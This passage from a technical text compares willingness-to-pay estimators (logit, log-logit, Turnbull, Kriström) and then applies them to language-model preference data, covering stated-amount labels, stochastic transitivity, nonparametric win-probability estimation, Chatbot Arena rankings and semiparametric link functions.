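The two curves fit about equally badly, so fit does not help us choose between them. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which sums the squared gaps between observed and fitted counts, each divided by the fitted count, is 12.2 for the logit and 12.3 for the log-logit. With two degrees of freedom, both curves fail the test at the 1% level because neither can follow the drop to 55% and the recovery to 60%. The areas under them from zero to $10 are also similar, at $5.39 for the logit and $5.27 for the log-logit. Beyond $10, where there are no data, the area under the logit is $1.94 and the area under the log-logit is infinite.

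Real surveys have the same problem. Kerr (2000), in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions*, fitted many variants of these curves to a survey about cleaning up the Waimakariri River in New Zealand. The more flexible curves fitted little better than the usual ones. The estimated median hardly depended on the choice of curve, but the estimated mean varied widely.

Economic theory limits what people can pay to their income, and Hanemann and Kanninen show that imposing this limit makes the mean finite for every curve. Bishop and Heberlein, who introduced the yes/no format with a log-logit curve in 1979, used a stricter limit, the highest price in their survey.

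### Pooling and the Turnbull lower bound

The Turnbull estimator, which economists took from a statistician's 1976 method for incomplete data, does not assume a curve. It requires only that the yes share never rises with the price. Where the data break this rule, the estimator pools neighbouring prices:

1. List the prices from lowest to highest, with the number of judges and yeses at each.
2. Compare each yes share with the next one.
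3. If the next share is higher, merge the two groups by adding up their yeses and their judges, and compute a common share.
4. Compare the merged group with the one before it. If the merged share is now the higher of the two, merge again.
5. Continue until no share is higher than the one before it.

In the example, $2 and $5 merge into a group with 115 yeses from 200 judges, a share of 0.575. This is below the 0.80 at $1 and above the 0.30 at $10, so the pooling stops. If only 57 of the 100 judges at $1 had said yes, the share there would have been 0.57, which is below the merged share of 0.575. All three prices would have merged into a group with 172 yeses from 300 judges, a share of 0.573.

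Pooling gives the maximum likelihood solution. Where the data rise but the required order forbids it, the permitted curve with the highest likelihood is flat, at the total number of yeses there divided by the total number of judges there. *Referendum Models and Negative Willingness to Pay* (Haab and McConnell, 1997) shows that Turnbull's iterative algorithm and pooling give the same shares, so the calculation can be done by hand.

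The shares only locate people between prices. If 80% accept $1 and 57.5% accept $2, then 22.5% have values of at least $1 but less than $2. The Turnbull lower bound gives each group the smallest value consistent with its answers:

lower bound = Σ Aⱼ · (Sⱼ − Sⱼ₊₁)

The sum runs over the prices, and the share after the highest price counts as zero. For the invented data it is

1 × 0.225 + 2 × 0 + 5 × 0.275 + 10 × 0.30 = $4.60

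This version keeps both of the pooled prices. Haab and McConnell's rule drops the higher one and treats the merged group as if all 200 judges had faced $2. The 27.5% share between the merged group and $10 then counts at $2 instead of $5, which lowers the bound from $4.60 to about $3.78. Both are valid lower bounds on the mean if the pooled shares are right, but $4.60 uses more of the information in the judges' answers. Anyone comparing two published Turnbull estimates should check which rule each survey used.

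The bound also depends on the prices offered. If the developer had stopped at $5, the bound from the same judges would have been $3.10. Adding a higher price while keeping the others can raise the bound but not lower it, apart from sampling error. Replacing the top price with a higher one can lower it. If nobody accepted the new price, the bound would fall from $4.60 to $3.10. Because it is a lower bound, the Turnbull figure is better suited to a court case about environmental damage, where a cautious number is easier to defend, than to a comparison of costs and benefits.

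### Kriström's estimator and the missing tail

Kriström's estimator joins the observed points with straight lines, starting from a yes share of 100% at a price of zero. Between two prices, the area is the width times the average of the two shares:

Σ (Aⱼ₊₁ − Aⱼ) · (Sⱼ + Sⱼ₊₁)/2

Up to $10 this gives $5.50. To finish the curve, the investigator needs a choke price, the price at which nobody would say yes. If the line continues downwards from the highest price A_J with slope −s, then

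choke price = A_J + S_J/s

Kriström took the slope from the two highest prices, which puts the choke price at $15.45 here and the mean at $6.32.

This slope can be very unstable. *Fat Tails, Flat Tails, and Willingness to Pay* (Lewis, Richardson and Whitehead, 2024) discusses a survey on protecting brown bears in which 6% of respondents accepted $350 and 6% accepted $500. Because the two shares were equal, the method used the third-highest price instead and gave a choke price of $612. If one fewer person had accepted $500, the choke price would have been $3,650. The paper favours an adjusted version, which starts from the highest price but takes its slope from a straight line fitted to all the answers. With this version, losing that one yes lowers the choke price only from $567 to $564.

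For the invented data, the adjusted choke price is $16.61 and the mean is $6.49. A linear probability model, which uses the fitted straight line for the whole curve, gives a mean of $6.48, the area of the triangle under the line.

But the adjustment still guesses the shape of the tail. To see how much the answers alone leave open, we can give each group the largest value consistent with its answers. Judges between two prices then count at the higher price, and judges who accepted $10 count at some cap C:

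upper bound = 6.40 + 0.30 × (C − 10)

If no judge's value exceeds $20, the mean is at most $9.40. If the cap is $50, the mean is at most $18.40. If the cap is $50,000, which is in the range of a person's yearly income, the mean is at most about $15,000.

| Estimate of the mean (or median where stated) | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Log-logit median | 4.54 |
| Turnbull lower bound | 4.60 |
| Logit mean | 5.87 |
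| Kriström | 6.32 |
| Linear probability model | 6.48 |
| Adjusted Kriström | 6.49 |
| Logit truncated mean | 7.33 |
| Upper bound, no value above $20 | 9.40 |
| Upper bound, no value above $50 | 18.40 |
| Log-logit mean | infinite |

Economists call it a fat tail when 20% or more of respondents still say yes at the highest price. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Parsons and Myers in which about 60% of surveys had one. Parsons and Myers warned that investigators could easily double or triple the estimated mean by choosing a higher top price. More flexible curves don't solve this, because there are no answers above the highest price to fit them to. *Nonparametric estimation of the distribution function in contingent valuation models* (Fiebig, Kohn and Leslie, 2009) has this limitation too, even though it estimates the shape of the link function from the data. The only direct remedy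 is to ask about higher prices until almost everyone says no.

### What happened in 120 surveys

When the data are good, the choice of estimator hardly matters. Whitehead and colleagues start with a textbook exercise in which the yes share falls steadily from 91% to 2% across ten prices from $5 to $50. Their six estimators all give estimates between $18 and $21.

They then applied the same estimators to 120 data sets from 51 published studies. The average data set had 433 respondents and seven prices. The yes share rose with the price in 22% of comparisons between neighbouring prices, and after pooling, an average of 23% of respondents still said yes at the highest price. Published data may understate the problem, because Lewis and colleagues, who assembled the collection, had to leave out 40 studies that reported too little detail, and those studies had an average yes share of 29% at the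 highest price.

The table shows the average estimates and the results of tests described below. The second column leaves out the 21 data sets in which the plain logit mean was negative.

| Estimator | Average, all data sets | Average, 99 data sets | Split-sample tests significant at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnbull | 332 | 332 | 60% |
| Adjusted Kriström | 533 | 540 | 73% |
| Logit mean | 234 | 409 | 26% |
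| Logit truncated mean | 1,100 | 617 | 37% |
| Log-logit median | 465 | 547 | 35% |
| Linear probability model | 1,088 | 586 | 38% |

These averages combine amounts in different currencies without converting them, so surveys with large nominal amounts dominate. Ratios within each data set are more informative. Lewis and colleagues found that Kriström's original estimate was on average 2.14 times the Turnbull bound, and the adjusted version 1.66 times. If the Kriström curve stops at the highest price, the ratio is 1.24, so most of the disagreement comes from the tail above that price. In a survey from Kuwait about the risk of death, 39% accepted the second-highest price and 38% the highest. The Turnbull bound was 1,389, the adjusted Kriström estimate 2,011 and the original one 50,828.

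The plain logit mean did worst. In 28% of the data sets it was either negative or not significantly above zero.

### Why the nonparametric intervals are narrower

Whitehead and colleagues also computed a t-statistic for each estimate (the estimate divided by its standard error). It averaged 11.9 for the Turnbull bound and 14.8 for the adjusted Kriström estimate, but only 7.7 for the truncated logit mean. The nonparametric methods' higher t-statistics may not mean they are more precise, because the invented data suggest another explanation.

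The variance of the Turnbull bound is

Σ wⱼ² · Sⱼ(1 − Sⱼ)/nⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of judges behind each share and wⱼ is the width of the price range that the share covers. The pooled group has 200 judges and covers the $4 from $1 to $5. The standard error comes to $0.27, compared with $0.59 for the plain logit mean and $0.75 for the truncated mean.

Pooling explains little of this gap, since the same formula gives $0.28 without it. Pooling can matter more when the shares at many prices are out of order, because it replaces them with a smooth average, while the parametric model still fits poorly.

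The logit mean has a wider interval than the Turnbull bound mostly because it extrapolates beyond the range of the data, which the Turnbull bound doesn't do. If we count only the area under the fitted logit curve up to $10, the standard error drops from $0.75 to $0.25, slightly less than Turnbull's, so the logit curve is just as precise over the range where there are data. The textbook data fit this explanation, since their tail is almost fully observed and the two standard errors are nearly equal, at $0.57 for Turnbull and $0.59 for the truncated mean.

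A narrow Turnbull interval can be a symptom of poor data, because the interval covers sampling error in the bound but not the distance between the bound and the mean. If all 400 judges had said yes, the bound would be $10 with a standard error of zero, but the developer would know nothing about how far above $10 the values lie. Whitehead and colleagues observed a milder form of this in their surveys, where each extra ten percentage points of yeses at the highest price raised the Turnbull t-statistic by 2.4.

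The interval may be wrong even for the bound. Mohn and Kanninen (2009), in *More Trouble with Turnbull*, point out that the usual formula relies on normally distributed shares, but the order constraint rules out part of that distribution. The resulting interval may be too narrow or too wide, depending on the data. The formula used here also treats the pooled groups as fixed, although a new sample of judges might need different pooling.

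The usual parametric interval comes from the delta method, which approximates the estimate as a linear function of α and β and produces a symmetric interval. But the estimate has β in its denominator, so values of β near zero imply very large values for the good. The Krinsky–Robb method accounts for this asymmetry by simulation. Whitehead and colleagues drew a million pairs of coefficients for each data set, computed the mean for each pair, and discarded the highest and lowest 2.5%. For the truncated mean, the simulated intervals were on average 1.65 times as wide as the delta-method ones, and they extended 2.66 times as far above the estimate as below it. According to their regression, the two intervals would have the same width at about 1,900 respondents, more than four times the average sample.

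### Do more significant results mean a better estimator?

Sixteen of the studies split their respondents into groups that received different versions of the survey. For example, some people heard about a larger reduction in a health risk than others, or knew that their payment would be real instead of hypothetical. These differences allowed 52 tests in which the investigators could predict which group should give the higher value.

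The last column of the table above shows how often a one-sided test found a significant difference with each estimator. The rates were 60% for Turnbull and 73% for the adjusted Kriström, compared with 35–38% for the truncated mean, the median and the linear model. The rate for the plain logit mean was 26%, but only 34 of its tests were possible because some of its values were negative. By these counts, tests using the nonparametric estimators found more differences, although some passages in the paper state the opposite.

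An estimator with more significant results isn't necessarily more sensitive, even though a difference was expected in every test. Nobody knows which of the differences were real, and there were no tests on identical groups to measure each estimator's false positive rate. If two groups face different prices, their Turnbull bounds can differ even when their values are the same. Whitehead and colleagues warn that tests relying only on nonparametric estimates may mislead.

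Part of the gap also arises because they fitted a separate logit to each group in the parametric tests, which makes each standard error large. When they refitted the two groups together with a common β for the 33 truncated-mean tests that had not been significant, 15 became significant. That would bring the total to 34 of 52 (65%), which is higher than Turnbull's rate. However, the data rejected a common β in nine of those 15 tests. Counting only the other six gives 25 of 52 (48%).

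### Asking for the amount itself

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) applied willingness to pay to language models, but they asked labellers for an amount instead of a yes or no. The labellers saw two responses to a prompt, picked the better one, and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

The motivation for asking "is it worth this much?" is a theorem by Whitfill and Slocum that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from ordinal data alone, however many comparisons it has. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. Comparisons record one win for A and two for B. A developer who cares mostly about the medical error prefers A, and one who weighs all prompts equally may prefer B, but both would give the same answer on every prompt. An algorithm given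 only those answers must choose the same model for both developers, so if their preferences differ, it chooses the wrong model for one of them.

The theorem assumes that answers to comparisons have no noise. When answers are noisy, the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each side. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor measure of importance, because nearly everyone would reject either a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice. The theorem also doesn't apply to threshold labels. They are yes/no answers too, but a judge who would pay $5 for the medical correction and not for the better wording has shown which matters more.

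A second theorem states that if the stated amounts cover every prompt and every pair of responses, fitting scores to them by least squares recovers the best model. The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person answering and that the amounts are accurate.

The dataset has over 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. One of the highest amounts, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a proper answer to a question about data structures over a response containing only a spreadsheet error message. A labeller gave 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". Labellers reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than picking a winner.

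Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts were more peaked than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails, which they count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in judgements of the same pair, but their distribution combines thousands of different pairs, so its shape also depends on how much those pairs differ in quality. The distribution is also of people's stated amounts, so it cannot show whether a fitted reward model has heavy-tailed errors.

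They then trained one model on the amounts and another on the same pairs with only the winner recorded. On held-out data, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower. Some of that advantage came from the training objective, because only the first model was trained to minimise squared error in those units. Even if the amounts had been random apart from their sign, the first model could have learned their typical size.

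A smaller experiment is more convincing because it tested the models' choices against the labellers' own. Labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the labeller's overall choice 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on winners. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

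Full-scale training on the real labels produced modest gains. The model trained on amounts won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on a standard benchmark, against 3.8% for the other model. On held-out pairs, it ranked the preferred response higher 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for the other model. When pairs were weighted by the stated amounts, these accuracies rose to 56.7% and 52.8%, so the improvement was concentrated on pairs that labellers considered important.

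The labels have clear limits. They came from five people, some of them undergraduates, and each training example had a single labeller. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers were consistent with one another about 67% of the time. Some stated their values in dollars and others relative to a reference improvement. None of them actually paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but economists take the possibility of a difference seriously, and 15 of the 52 tests above were about it.

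### Threshold labels for comparing models

Threshold labels could replace the stated amounts, but collecting them for every pair of responses would be expensive. The invented example used 400 labels on one pair and still left the lower bound uncertain by about 50 cents either way. A more practical use would be to estimate the average benefit of replacing one model with another. The developer would draw a new prompt for each judge, show both models' responses, and attach a random price. The share of yes answers at each price would estimate how often, across prompts and judges, the improvement is worth at least that much, and the Turnbull formula would give a lower bound on the average gain.

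A new model usually gives worse responses to some prompts. If the developer only asks judges what an improvement is worth, every worse response gets a no, however much worse it is. The developer would also have to ask what it is worth to keep the old response, and then subtract the average loss from the average gain. A cautious estimate therefore needs a lower bound on the gains and an upper bound on the losses. If many judges still say yes at the highest price for avoiding a loss, their answers alone give no upper bound, and the developer can't rule out that a few dangerous mistakes outweigh all the improvements.

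## Estimators that assume only an order among responses

The Turnbull estimator doesn't need an assumed curve because prices come in a known order. Paired labels have no prices, but an investigator can still assume that the responses have an order from best to worst and that the win probabilities are consistent with it. This is harder because the investigator must estimate the order from the same labels as the probabilities.

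### Weak and strong transitivity

Write P(A, B) for the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, so that P(B, A) = 1 − P(A, B). Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that majorities fit into one order:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½

Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that a longer step down the order never produces a smaller majority:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ max{P(A, B), P(B, C)}

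Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The weak condition then requires that at least 50% prefer A to C. The strong condition requires at least 80%, the larger of the two percentages, and a moderate version requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all of these. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, neither score gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two, so it is at least as large as either. Because the logistic curve rises, P(A, C) is then at least as large as either probability. The same argument works for Thurstone's normal curve or any other rising link function. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this narrower class linear stochastic transitivity and builds its rankings on it.

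*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses an example with four cars to show that the reverse does not hold. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and each is more comfortable than the next. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. The resulting probabilities include P(1, 2) = 6/8, P(3, 4) = 5/8, P(1, 3) = 7/8 and P(2, 4) = 1.

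These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, but no single score per car can produce them. Since 6/8 is more than 5/8, the score gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. If we add the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both, the gap between cars 1 and 3 would exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4, so P(1, 3) could not be below P(2, 4). Annotators might behave like these buyers if they choose by accuracy when one response contains a glaring error and by style when neither does.

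Shah and colleagues prove that some strongly transitive tables are at least a fixed distance from every one-score model, whatever the link function or number of items. They also cite experiments by Ballinger and Wilcox in which the data rejected every parametric curve tried but usually did not reject strong transitivity.

### One table, three fits

Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three drafts, A, B and C. Eighty prefer A to B, 80 prefer B to C, and 70 prefer A to C.

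| Pair | Raw share | Bradley–Terry | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.767 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.767 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.767 |

The raw shares satisfy weak transitivity but not strong transitivity, because A's majority over C is the smallest of the three.

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along the order. Odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C imply 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94%, but the data show only 70%. The fit has to compromise. B's score lies halfway between the other two, and the gap d on each side solves

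σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.5

where 1.5 is A's 150 wins divided by 100. The solution is d = 0.756, which gives the shares in the table.

Because every pair has the same number of labels, this Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each draft's total wins, which are 150, 100 and 50. Shares of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82 would have produced the same totals and therefore the same scores. The fit ignores which drafts those wins came against, so the pair with the closest result in the data is the most one-sided in the fit.

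*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. When no set of scores matches the true probabilities, the fitted compromise therefore depends on how often the developer sends each pair to annotators. If 1,000 people had compared A with C and 700 had preferred A, the three raw shares would not change, but the fitted ones would be 0.62, 0.62 and 0.72.

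The strong-transitivity fit uses the order A, B, C because any other order would force at least one majority of 70% or more down to 50%. Under this order, A's share against C must be at least as high as A's share against B and B's share against C, but the observed share is lower than both. The fit therefore pools all three pairs, as in the Turnbull estimator, and gives each a share of 230 wins out of 300, or 0.767.

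This fit removes the dip, along with any difference between the shares for neighbouring drafts and for drafts two places apart. No strictly rising link function could produce three equal shares above one half, because the gap between A and C would be the sum of two positive gaps, and so larger than either. The pooled share also depends on how many people judge each pair. With the 900 extra labels on A and C, it would be 0.717.

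For the original table, the observed counts are about 14,000 times as probable under the pooled shares as under the Bradley–Terry shares. They are only about six times more probable again under the raw shares, which always fit best because each pair has its own parameter. Assuming an order therefore worsens the fit only a little here, much less than assuming a single score with a logistic link.

The dip could still be real. A and B might differ in one obvious way that makes the choice easy, while A and C differ in many ways that annotators weigh differently. Strong transitivity rules out a real dip, so if there is one, the pooled estimate will stay wrong however many labels each pair has.

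### Estimating a large table of win probabilities

The win probabilities for n responses form an n × n matrix M, where Mᵢⱼ is the probability that response i beats response j, and Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ = 1. Shah and colleagues state the strong condition in terms of a ranking. If i ranks above j, then Mᵢₖ ≥ Mⱼₖ for every response k. This version differs from the formula above only when some pairs are exactly tied. When the rows and columns are ordered from highest to lowest rank, entries never fall from left to right and never rise from top to bottom.

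Their analysis assumes one label per pair and bounds the worst-case mean squared error per entry. The least-squares estimator picks the permitted matrix closest to the table of zeros and ones. Its error is at most of order log² n/n, and no estimator can do better than order 1/n. Maximum likelihood with the correct link function also achieves 1/n, so dropping the link function increases the worst-case error by at most a factor of order log² n.

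This is possible because an order contains little information. Specifying one of the n! rankings takes roughly n log₂ n bits, while the number of labels grows as n²/2. Strong transitivity lets labels on many pairs inform the estimate for each pair. Under weak transitivity, even if we knew the ranking, the probability that the higher-ranked response wins could be anywhere between ½ and 1 for every pair, so a label on one pair would give no further information about another. Shah and colleagues prove that under the weak or moderate condition, the worst-case error doesn't shrink with one label per pair.

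The least-squares fit is hard to compute because the ranking is unknown. For a given ranking, the problem is manageable and is essentially pooling in two dimensions. But three responses have 6 possible rankings, ten have 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Shah and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can compute the fit in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of n.

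One simple method, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels and then fits the matrix, can fail badly. Suppose responses in groups 1 and 2 beat each other half the time, but group 1 always beats group 3, while group 2 beats group 3 only 75% of the time. Group 1 should rank first, but ranking group 2 first contradicts no more labels on average. The method works if the better response in every pair wins more than half the time, by at least a fixed margin, but the algorithm that guarantees this was too slow for the paper's simulations.

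A more practical method, singular value thresholding, doesn't look for a ranking:

1. Arrange the labels in an n × n table of zeros and ones.
2. Decompose the table into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one number per row and one number per column, with a strength called its singular value.
3. Subtract 2.1√n from every singular value, and drop the patterns for which the result is negative. Noise alone rarely produces a pattern stronger than this.
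4. Add up the remaining patterns and move any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

Keeping s patterns adds noise of order s/n, and leaving out the rest of an ordered matrix adds an error of at most order 1/s. The two balance at s = √n, which gives an error of order 1/√n. The resulting matrix is not necessarily ordered.

| Assumption | Method | Worst-case squared error | Practical to compute? |
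|---|---|---|---|
| One score, known link | Maximum likelihood | 1/n | Yes |
| Strong transitivity | Least squares over all rankings | At most log² n/n | No known method |
| Strong transitivity, clear majorities | Ranking, then least squares | At most log² n/n | Only in theory |
| Strong transitivity | Singular value thresholding | 1/√n | Yes |
| Moderate or weak transitivity | Any | Does not shrink | – |

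The table leaves out constants. If they were all 1, an error of 1/√n would mean a typical mistake of 10 percentage points at n = 10,000, compared with 1 point for 1/n. The logarithm also matters at realistic sample sizes. At n = 1,000, log² n/n is 0.048 and 1/√n is 0.032, so the guarantee for least squares is not clearly better than the one for thresholding.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) gives a polynomial-time sorting algorithm with an error of about n^(−3/4), or a typical mistake of 3 points in the same example. *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) closes the gap for a related ranking model. For strong transitivity, the existence of a gap is still a conjecture, according to the survey *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (2025).

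Shah and colleagues also compared thresholding with a Thurstone fit on five kinds of simulated matrix. The Thurstone fit was more accurate when its own model generated the labels, and it did well on Bradley–Terry data too. In two other cases its error stopped falling as n grew, while the error from thresholding kept falling. In one of these, the better item won 90% of the time against every worse item, regardless of the gap between them. The Thurstone curve can't reproduce that pattern, because its win probability rises with the gap.

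Some recent methods assume a different structure instead of a single order. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that a few patterns nearly determine the matrix, which allows cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) mixes several Bradley–Terry orders and estimates the number of orders from the data.

### Responses that nobody has compared

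If nobody has compared a fourth draft, D, with any of the others, strong transitivity allows it to take any place in the order, so its probability of beating A could be anything from 0 to 1. No number of additional labels on the other three drafts would narrow this range.

Typical reward data come close to this situation. Shah and colleagues prove that if people compare each pair of n responses with probability p, the worst-case error under strong transitivity is at least of order 1/(pn), where pn is roughly the number of comparisons per response. If each response appears in one comparison, adding more responses therefore does not reduce this error. A reward model also has to score responses generated after the annotators finished.

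An unrestricted win matrix is therefore useful for a small, fixed set of items that people compare repeatedly. For language-model outputs, the estimator needs features or a kernel (a function that measures how similar two items are) to apply evidence about one text to another.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a kernel. They start with a probability distribution over possible score functions f. Before any labels arrive, the scores of any set of items are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance

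K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) · ‖x − x′‖²)

where x and x′ are the items' features and κ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. This prior is nonparametric because it does not restrict f to a formula with a fixed number of weights. With enough data, f can follow almost any continuous shape. The link function is still fixed in advance, as Thurstone's normal curve Φ, with noise of standard deviation s in each score. Fitting and prediction go as follows:

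1. Compute the kernel for every pair of distinct items in the data.
2. Find the scores that maximise the prior probability times the likelihood. This is a convex problem, so a standard optimiser will not get stuck at a false peak.
3. Approximate the uncertainty around those scores with a normal distribution.
4. For a new pair, use the kernel to calculate the mean m and variance v of the score difference. The predicted win probability is Φ(m / √(2s² + v)).

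For the three drafts, we give each score a prior variance of 1, with no prior correlation between drafts, and set s√2 to 1. The fitted shares are then within one percentage point of the Bradley–Terry shares. The flexible prior does not help reproduce the dip, because each draft still has one score and the link function is still a fixed rising curve.

The kernel does help with draft D. Suppose D has a prior correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B or C. D's expected score is then 0.8 times A's, and the model gives it a 62% chance of beating B, compared with 67% for A. D's chance is lower partly because its expected score is lower and partly because its score is more uncertain. A draft unlike all three would have a 50% chance against B, and its variance would stay at the prior value.

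These estimates depend on the kernel measuring the right kind of similarity. If it assigns high similarity to two medical answers because they share a vocabulary, a dangerous answer may get about the same score as a careful one.

Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five standard datasets with 100 to 1,000 training pairs each. It predicted the wrong winner in 12.1–17.8% of test pairs, compared with 13.3–20.4% for a support vector machine. The improvement was statistically significant on three of the datasets. Known numerical targets determined the winners, so the tests involved no disagreement among annotators.

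Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items but hardly depends on the number of comparisons. This suits data in which people compare a few items many times, but reward datasets contain many responses, each compared only a few times. With 40,000 comparisons between 80,000 different responses, the kernel matrix would have 6.4 billion entries, so developers would need an approximation. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes extensions for people who cannot tell similar items apart and for choices that involve several conflicting scores.

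### Nonparametric estimates from Chatbot Arena

On a leaderboard, the items are language models instead of individual responses, so each pair can collect many votes. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, estimate the probability μⱼₖ(x) that model j beats model k on prompt x, without assuming a link function or even an order. They then summarise the probabilities with a chosen function F and average over prompts:

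θ = E[F(μ(X))]

One choice of F is the Borda score, a model's average probability of beating the others. Treating the three drafts as models gives Borda scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Another choice is the set of scores whose differences best fit the log-odds by least squares. For the drafts, neighbouring scores then differ by 0.745, close to the 0.756 from maximum likelihood. A third, rank centrality, is the share of time a person would spend on each model if they kept switching to another model with a probability that depends on how often it wins. The shares are 39% for A, 31% for B and 30% for C, so B and C are nearly equal although 80% of people prefer B to C. Even with a perfect estimate of the win probabilities, the investigator still has to decide what a score should mean.

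The simplest estimator trains a machine-learning model to predict the votes, then applies F to the predictions to get the scores. Frauen and colleagues call this the plug-in estimator, and any systematic error in the predictions carries over to the scores. Their debiased estimator adds a correction for each actual vote. The correction is the difference between the vote and the prediction, multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to that prediction and divided by the probability that the pair was put to a vote on that prompt. Each prediction comes from a model trained on other prompts, so memorised votes cannot mask prediction errors.

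In simulations with known true scores and 1,000 to 3,000 samples, nominal 95% intervals from the plug-in estimator contained the true score in 5–20% of runs. The debiased intervals did so in 91–97% of runs for Borda scores and rank centrality, and in 85–90% for the Bradley–Terry-type scores. In most settings, the debiased estimates had about half the error of the plug-in estimates, or less.

Another simulation varied how far the preferences departed from the Bradley–Terry model. The estimator that assumed this model was the most accurate when the preferences followed it, but the estimator based on least-squares log-odds did better when they did not. Using the nonparametric approach therefore reduces accuracy when the simpler model is correct.

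The researchers then analysed Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts and 20 language models. Voters could choose either model, call a tie, or call both answers bad. The predictions came from decision trees that used a toxicity score and a 100-number summary of the words in each prompt. All three kinds of score gave rankings largely consistent with an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley–Terry-type scores differed from it most. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this comparison does not show which kind of score is best. The plug-in and debiased scores were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width.

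Twenty models form 190 pairs, so one vote per prompt would give each pair about 174 votes on average. Frauen and colleagues warn that the correction becomes unstable when some pairs are rarely compared, because it divides by a very small probability. This problem is far more extreme for pairs of individual responses, most of which are never compared. The method can rank the models that produced the responses, but a developer who wants to score a new response still needs a function of its text.

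## Keeping a score but leaving the link function free

A developer can keep a function that scores each response and drop only the assumption that the link function is logistic. The result is a single-index model:

P(yes) = Ψ(t)

Here t is the difference between two responses' scores, and Ψ is any curve that rises from 0 to 1. The name comes from t, because the prompt and the two responses can affect the answer only through this one number. This model is more flexible than Bradley–Terry and, unlike an unrestricted table of win probabilities, can still score a text that nobody has compared.

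To see what a wrong curve can do, suppose annotators favour whichever draft they see first by 1.5 points. The developer shows the drafts in random order and doesn't record it. If the remaining noise is logistic with a slope of 4, a draft that is truly u points better wins with probability

½σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(u + 1.5))

The curve is almost flat near zero, where the bias determines most comparisons, and steep around 1.5. Suppose three drafts, A, B and C, have true scores of 3, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often.

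| Pair | True gap | Yes share | Bradley–Terry gap | Bradley–Terry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.940 | 3.31 | 0.965 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.560 | 0.34 | 0.584 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.999 | 3.64 | 0.975 |

A's true lead over B is twice B's lead over C, but the Bradley–Terry fit makes it almost ten times as large.

### Three estimators from econometrics

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, adapts their methods to language models.

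Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, chooses the weights that give the preferred option the higher score in as many comparisons as possible, without assuming a link function. It requires only that the better option win more than half the time, so the amount of noise can differ from pair to pair. But it doesn't use how one-sided each comparison is, and its objective jumps as the weights change. With n labels, the error in the weights shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for logistic regression. In 1992 Joel Horowitz replaced the jumps with a smooth function, which makes the error shrink faster if the true probabilities are smooth.

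For each candidate set of weights, Stephen Cosslett's 1983 estimator finds the rising curve with the highest likelihood given the answers. It then chooses the weights whose best curve has the highest likelihood overall. Statisticians call this profiling out the curve.

In 1993 Roger Klein and Richard Spady replaced the best-fitting curve with a local average. They estimated the chance of a yes at a given t as the average answer among comparisons with similar values of t, then plugged these averages into the likelihood. According to Kallus, this method has the smallest possible large-sample variance when the link is unknown.

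Economists usually wanted to know the weights, for instance to learn how much commuters dislike waiting. Kallus wants the language model obtained from the scores, so he can allow large neural networks whose individual weights have no meaning.

### Why a language model already contains a score

Kallus starts with a slightly different objective from the one in the first section. Instead of choosing the penalty weight β, the developer chooses a budget κ for the average KL divergence from the original model. If the budget is tight enough to matter, the best policy has the same exponential form as before:

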